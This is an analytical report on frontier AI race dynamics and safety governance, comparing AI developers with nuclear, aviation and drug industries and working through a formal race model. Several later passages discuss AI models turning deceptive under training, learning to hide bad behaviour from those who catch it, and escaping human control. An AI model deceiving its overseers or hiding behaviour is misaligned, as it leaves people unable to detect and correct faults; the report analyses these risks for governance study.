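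The American government has now asked AI companies to hire outside auditors. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. If SpaceX hires a serious auditor, this would be the first time outsiders have looked closely at one of the companies with a failing grade.

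However, the minimum standards for companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors. Each company will presumably also pay its own auditor. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose such ties and want companies to be prevented from shopping around for a lenient auditor. Without such rules, the audits could resemble Responsible Care in its early years, when chemical companies had to take part but lost nothing by doing badly.

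Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, signed the French-led Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The alerts could be the more useful part, because an alert to Babcock & Wilcox's customers might have prevented the Three Mile Island accident.

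## Whether the precedent carries over to AI

Outside audits, incident alerts and industry bodies have come to AI from older industries. How much they help will depend partly on which developers pose the danger, and people who worry about AI disagree about that.

### Where the danger lies

*Racing through a minefield* (Karnofsky, 2022) compares AI developers to people racing across a minefield in which a single mine can hurt them all. Karnofsky hopes that cautious developers, who take the risk of misaligned AI very seriously, will always be able to contain those who do not, either by stopping them from releasing misaligned systems or by stopping those systems from causing a catastrophe. Containment may require powerful AI, for example to find and repair weaknesses in software before another developer's system exploits them. If cautious developers stopped building AI, the incautious would end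 up with the strongest systems.

Even if a safe system took only about 10% more effort than a dangerous one, many developers might try to skip the extra effort. Karnofsky uses arms control as the precedent. The United States already watches other countries for signs of nuclear weapons work, and governments could look for dangerous AI projects in a similar way. Karnofsky, who has since joined Anthropic, also points out that this view is weakened by how easily every developer will believe that its own systems are safer than everyone else's.

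Other people look first to the capability leaders, because only the most powerful systems could do the greatest harm. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) builds this idea into an economic model of two competing firms. A safety threshold, which stands for things like the state of alignment research, rises at a steady rate. The model assumes that the risk of disaster depends only on how far the more capable firm has gone beyond the threshold, so the less capable firm adds none. METR's reviewers judged Anthropic's models to be low-risk mainly because they were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, which is consistent with this assumption.

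Nuclear power offers a parallel, since a very small reactor cannot cause another Chernobyl however badly its staff run it. But a small reactor stays small, whereas an AI developer a year behind the leader may have today's most dangerous capabilities in a year. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this does not matter if the safety threshold has risen far enough by then. If the world's defences improve too slowly for that, developers some way behind the leader are dangerous too.

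Some people at the leading companies think that no developer is careful enough for the distinction between more and less careful developers to matter. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, quoted in *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026), believes that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to continue responsibly at full speed for much longer. A commentator in *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a discussion of an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the world is about to take a path likely to kill everyone and that "the responsible one" can offer only a slight moderation. Quartz read Amodei's essay as a warning that nobody inside the race can be trusted to slow it down.

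According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI staff who want to slow down include Leo Gao, who compares the coming acceleration of AI to a runaway chain reaction, and Alex Zhao, who compares the race to the Manhattan Project. Zhao warns that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. The RBMK reactor may be a closer precedent, because every station had the same faulty control rods, however well its staff ran it.

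Much of this disagreement is about the level of risk at the most careful developer, which nobody can yet measure. If that risk is tiny, as in the earlier example where the careful operators had a 0.1% yearly chance of disaster, most of the work of preventing a disaster is containing the other developers. If it is several per cent a year, helping a careful developer to win the race is itself dangerous.

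### What researchers have taken from other industries

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Many are about nuclear weapons and governments' attempts to control them. A newer group looks at the safety of nuclear power stations, often alongside aviation and medicines. Hatz finds this newer work fairly optimistic that regulators can adapt safety measures that worked in those industries for AI.

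Critics of the nuclear analogy object that AI is software, which is hard to detect, that private companies control it, and that governments do not agree about its dangers as they did about nuclear dangers after Hiroshima. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that a comparison can be useful without a close match, because we also learn something by discovering that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. This is a good defence of the analogy as a source of ideas, but it is less helpful for predicting whether careless AI developers will have most of the accidents, because that prediction requires the industries to be alike in the relevant ways.

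One of the histories in Hatz's review bears on the timing claim. In it, Ord found that Soviet spies had undermined the Manhattan Project's security, and concluded that a leading AI developer's key ideas would leak at a similar rate. Rivals would then stay close behind, so a developer that left its safety work until just before it had a powerful system would have very little time to do it.

*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws four lessons each from aviation and nuclear power. It concludes that voluntary initiatives can be useful in AI because they draw on the companies' own expertise and resources, and it makes recommendations to bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum. However, it covers two industries in which such bodies had been key to improving safety. It leaves out chemicals, where the voluntary Responsible Care programme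 did not make its members cut pollution any faster. RAND, a research organisation, studied a wider group of seven American compliance regimes for lessons on AI security. It doubts that self-regulation is adequate when companies are competing, but warns that very strict requirements could keep small firms out.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that AI companies share a reputation, as nuclear utilities do, so an accident like Three Mile Island at one of them would hurt them all. That would give them a reason to police each other, perhaps with the help of a joint insurer that charges safer companies less. The incentive is probably weaker in AI than in nuclear power, because American utilities mostly did not compete with each other. An AI developer whose rival has an accident might lose some of the public's trust but gain some of the rival's customers.

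*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) contrasts AI with medicines, where strict approval, legal liability and buyers who prefer proven products discourage companies from cutting corners. This fits new drugs in rich countries, but it fits badly with India's contaminated cough syrups or the American generics market, where hospitals cannot judge quality and buy the cheapest product. AI customers also struggle to judge safety, so generics may be the better comparison.

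The most encouraging study is of aviation. Gupta (2020), in *Research summary*, describes a report by Will Hunt, who interviewed people in the industry about how it was adopting AI. Hunt found little evidence that competition would overwhelm safety, and saw signs of a gentle race to the top. Companies were using automation to plan routes and predict when parts would need maintenance, but were not giving it full control of the flight. Military aviation was even more cautious. Competing on safety was taboo. When an Airbus advertisement implied that its aircraft were safer than Boeing's, airlines objected so strongly that Airbus retracted it.

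But Hunt studied companies adding AI to an industry that already had strict certification, which may explain their caution better than the market does. AI developers face no comparable certification. The 737 MAX is also hard to reconcile with a race to the top, since Boeing was hurrying to match a new Airbus. Hunt cites the crashes as evidence of how much a safety failure costs a manufacturer. They cost Boeing an enormous amount, but the risk of such a loss did not stop it from letting MCAS rely on a single sensor.

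### A model of the race

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple model to show how competition can push every team to take risks. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

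A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, a team does not care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

A weaker team can win by taking fewer precautions. Each team's score is its capability minus its safety level. A team with a capability of 1.0 and a safety level of 0.3 scores 0.7 and beats a team with a capability of 1.4 and a safety level of 0.9, which scores 0.5. The stronger team therefore has a reason to cut its precautions. The teams keep adjusting until none can gain by changing its safety level, a state called a Nash equilibrium.

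Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut raises the risk of disaster by *ε*. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, which gives

*s* = *μ* / (*en*)

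or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. More teams or more enmity mean less safety. A higher *μ* means more safety, because skimping gains a team little when skill mostly decides the race.

If every team knows everyone's capability, the leader goes just fast enough to discourage the team in second place. Suppose the leader is ahead by *Δ* and chooses safety *s*. To win, the second team has to choose a safety level just below *s* − *Δ*, and its expected payoff is then the same as that level. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The two payoffs are equal when *s* = *Δ*/*e*, so the leader chooses that safety level. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety level is 0.2, and its AI has an 80% chance of causing a disaster.

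For an enmity of 1 and a *μ* of 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Whose capability a team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Halving the enmity cuts the five-team risk from 60% to 20% if no team knows its own or its rivals' capability, and from 67% to about 45% in the other two cases. Adding teams usually raises the risk, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

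In the model's equilibrium, the most capable team always wins. If teams know only their own capability, the winner also takes the most precautions, though fewer than it would without the race. Any disaster therefore happens at the capability leader, and the other teams contribute to it simply by being close behind. This supports those who worry most about leaders. But the model cannot represent Karnofsky's incautious developer, because it assumes that every team knows exactly how dangerous its choices are and that all teams fear a disaster equally.

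#### Evidence and later models

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people who raced in pairs. In each round a player moved either 1 step safely or 1.5 steps unsafely. The unsafe move also gave a higher immediate payoff, but it raised the risk that the player would suffer a setback if they won or tied the race. Winners tended to have chosen the unsafe move more often than losers, and players were more likely to choose it right after their opponent had.

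The claim in the paper's title has weaker support. Players who were behind did take more risks, but the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. The researchers also looked for it only after the data had failed to support their preregistered hypotheses. They had expected players to be more careful when the risk was higher, yet people facing a maximum risk of 90% played unsafely about as often as those facing 60%. Players also risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt rival developers too.

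Armstrong and colleagues found that teams are safest when they know nothing about each other. In their model, teams choose only once, so they can use what they know to race but not to cooperate. Fudenberg and Koh reach nearly the opposite conclusion because firms in their model can change speed at any time. A firm can slow down, watch its rival, and speed up again if the rival keeps racing. When the risk of disaster is high enough, both firms hold back out of self-interest, and when it is low, both race. Hidden capabilities make restraint harder because a firm can build up a lead in secret before its rival can respond. AI developers make many choices over several years, so Fudenberg and Koh's result is more relevant to them, provided they judge the risk correctly.

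Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much coordination might achieve, using the AI Futures Project's scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Three racing developers take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A limit on research that applied to all three would extend this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to about 4%. Restraint by one developer would achieve much less, because its rivals would only partly slow down. If every developer had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would still be 54%. Gan's model predicts that the White House Accord will not slow the race, because it audits safety without limiting speed. These figures depend on an assumed scenario, so they are much better evidence about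 how the incentives work than about how dangerous AI is.

#### How well older industries fit

Boeing fits the race model best because it was a leading manufacturer that cut corners under pressure from one close rival. Generic drugs partly fit, since Indian-made drugs had more reports of harm only among older products, where competition is strongest. But drug makers compete on price, and many can sell the same product at once, so no single company wins by being first. Whether AI is more like a race or the drug market depends on how long the first developer's advantage lasts.

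American nuclear utilities had little to gain from each other's failures, so their enmity was close to zero, and the model predicts that they would have taken every precaution. The accident at Three Mile Island still happened. The staff misunderstood their instruments, partly because nobody had passed on the lesson of Davis-Besse; they were not trading safety for speed. In the model, a team gets exactly the level of safety it chooses, but many of the operators in these accidents were much less safe than they thought. Slowing the race would give AI developers more time to find such mistakes, but would not ensure that they found them.

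The model also assumes that teams would prefer to be careful if their rivals were too. In a July 2025 interview with Wiblin, Karnofsky strongly rejected the idea that AI developers all wish they could slow down but feel forced to race. If some simply want to go fast, offering them an agreement will not change much.

### How AI differs from reactors and airliners

The damage from an aircraft crash or a meltdown is limited. In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) compares the worst cases in several industries. The collision of two airliners at Tenerife in 1977 killed 583 people. A 1975 US government report put the upper limit for a reactor accident at 3,000 deaths soon afterwards and 60,000 later deaths from cancer. By one estimate, a pathogen that escaped from a laboratory could kill tens of millions. The worst AI failures might be closer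 in scale to a pathogen escape, especially if an uncontrolled system used a pathogen as a weapon.

Because an AI failure could spread, the number of accidents matters less and the chance of at least one disaster matters more. Governments therefore cannot ignore a careless developer just because it has few users. Market access rules also become less effective. The EU could protect its passengers by banning Nepali airlines, but keeping a careless developer's products out of Europe would not protect Europeans from a system that had escaped human control somewhere else.

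Airlines became safe partly because the industry survived its accidents and learned from them. Bauranov's *Crash Course for Robotaxis* (2026) reports that fatal accidents fell from 10 per 100 million miles in the 1930s to 0.1 in the 1970s. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report near misses confidentially to a NASA system. The University of North Dakota's *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (2025) explains that analysts combine such reports with other data to look for warning signs before anyone is hurt.

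AI developers have had plenty of survivable incidents too, but it is harder to know what they have learned from them. *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* describes a scenario in which companies train their systems against every kind of bad behaviour they catch. Incidents become very rare, and one speaker takes this as proof of safety. Another replies that the systems may only have become better at not getting caught. Faults in aircraft do not adapt to avoid detection, so if an airline's near misses fall by 90%, it has probably become safer, as long as its staff are still reporting them. The same fall at an AI developer could also mean that its models have become more deceptive. This is a reason to doubt even careful developers, who may not be able to learn from small accidents as careful airlines did.

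Ortega proposes requiring developers to set out, before releasing a system, the argument that it is no threat to national security, and then to report anything that weakens a claim in that argument within 24 hours of discovering it. This might help because developers would report some warning signs even when nobody had been hurt, although they would still have to notice them first.

Some safety methods are much cheaper to copy in AI than in older industries. Protecting Fukushima from a 15-metre wave would have meant major construction, but an AI developer can adopt a published training method without building anything. This should help less careful developers catch up, which counts against the timing claim. But cost was not always the main obstacle in the past. Some drug makers did not test for diethylene glycol even though a cheap test was available.

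Explaining a safety method can also give away secrets. Hatz cites a study by Ding of American cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety. Sharing the more complex technologies required close collaboration as well as information, and the countries had to trust each other because each risked exposing something sensitive. An AI developer might also have to reveal how its models work to explain how it keeps them safe.

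Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, are just as easy to copy. Anyone who steals them, or downloads them from a developer that publishes them, gets the system's capabilities without the staff who know its faults. Nobody could copy a reactor this way. Easy copying therefore helps less careful developers become more capable as well as safer, and a developer in a hurry is likely to copy the capabilities first.

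A developer some months behind may also face dangers that the leaders have already faced. If a leading model is very good at breaking into computers, its developer can warn software companies, which can fix the weaknesses before a less careful developer's model reaches the same level. This is a strong reason to worry more about leaders than laggards. But older industries often failed to act on early warnings. Davis-Besse had much the same failure 18 months before Three Mile Island, and Blayais flooded more than a decade before Fukushima.

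The leaders also need a long enough lead. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous, and spending more on safety can increase the risk by leading developers to release less mature systems sooner. The lead also needs to be longer for some dangers than for others. Companies can often repair software in days or weeks, but developing and distributing a vaccine against a new disease takes far longer.

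One AI model may serve millions of people, so all of them are exposed to any fault in it, just as every 737 MAX had the same flaw in MCAS. This raises the biggest developers' share of the expected harm, even if smaller ones are more careless. It also makes repairs easier, because a developer can correct a model on its own servers for all its users at once, whereas refitting the RBMKs took years. But if people have downloaded the weights, the developer cannot make them install the correction.

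Developers' systems may also share faults, because developers train them in much the same way. If rewarding behaviour that looks good tends to produce deceptive systems, it could do so at careful and careless companies alike. Ranking developers by how careful they are would then reveal as little about the main danger as ranking Soviet nuclear stations would have in 1985. This is the best argument that no developer is careful enough, but it holds only if the careful ones have no method that removes the fault.

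### Would a disaster at a careless developer raise standards?

Older industries have often reformed quickly after a disaster. Congress passed a new drug law the year after the sulfanilamide deaths. Polio vaccine makers accepted stricter rules about a month after the first reports of polio cases linked to Cutter's vaccine, and American utilities founded INPO nine months after Three Mile Island. Reform was weaker where nobody could force companies to comply or where an industry had thousands of companies. The chemical industry took about four years after Bhopal to start Responsible Care, which at first had no penalties. India's new testing rule after the cough syrup deaths abroad covered only exports. Like the polio vaccine industry, AI has few leading developers, but no regulator can stop all of them from releasing a product.

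Precursors led to much less reform than disasters did. The accident at Leningrad in 1975, the stuck valve at Davis-Besse and the death of a worker at Bhopal in 1981 each came before a disaster that it might have helped to prevent. This record probably makes people look worse at learning than they are, because when a precursor leads to a successful repair, there is no disaster to investigate. French plants, for example, reviewed their flood defences after Blayais.

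Other developers might learn very little from a disaster at one already known to be careless. Western nuclear companies could dismiss Chernobyl as a Soviet accident, but after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, American utilities could not easily claim that its operator, Metropolitan Edison, was nothing like them. If the first AI disaster happens at a company with failing safety grades, companies with better grades will have an excuse to change nothing. The public may not accept that excuse. If people blame AI in general, all developers will suffer and will have the same reason to act together that utilities had after Three Mile Island.

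Some AI leaders have already reacted to smaller shocks. According to Axios, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said a breach at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and had forced OpenAI to pause training its models. Amodei writes that safety advocates, including Anthropic, had long asked only for modest measures such as transparency laws, because nothing more seemed possible. Claude Mythos Preview then helped make the danger undeniable by showing that the most advanced models pose real risks to cybersecurity. Fudenberg and Koh report that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter urging the US government to support international work on tools for slowing AI development. This is a better response than most accident precursors got in the nuclear industry, but apart from OpenAI's pause it consists mostly of statements.

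A real disaster could make much stronger measures possible for a time. Hatz describes Zaidi and Dafoe's history of the years around Hiroshima, when great powers seriously discussed handing all dangerous nuclear work to an international organisation. By 1951 that opportunity was gone. The Soviet Union had rejected the American proposal, the Baruch Plan, which it saw as an attempt to preserve American dominance. An AI treaty that locked in one country's lead would probably meet the same objection.

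A fast response can also be the wrong one. After a valve stuck at Three Mile Island, the utility added an indicator light that later misled its staff. After a frightening incident, an AI developer could make a similar mistake by training its model until the behaviour no longer appears, if the model has only learned to hide it.
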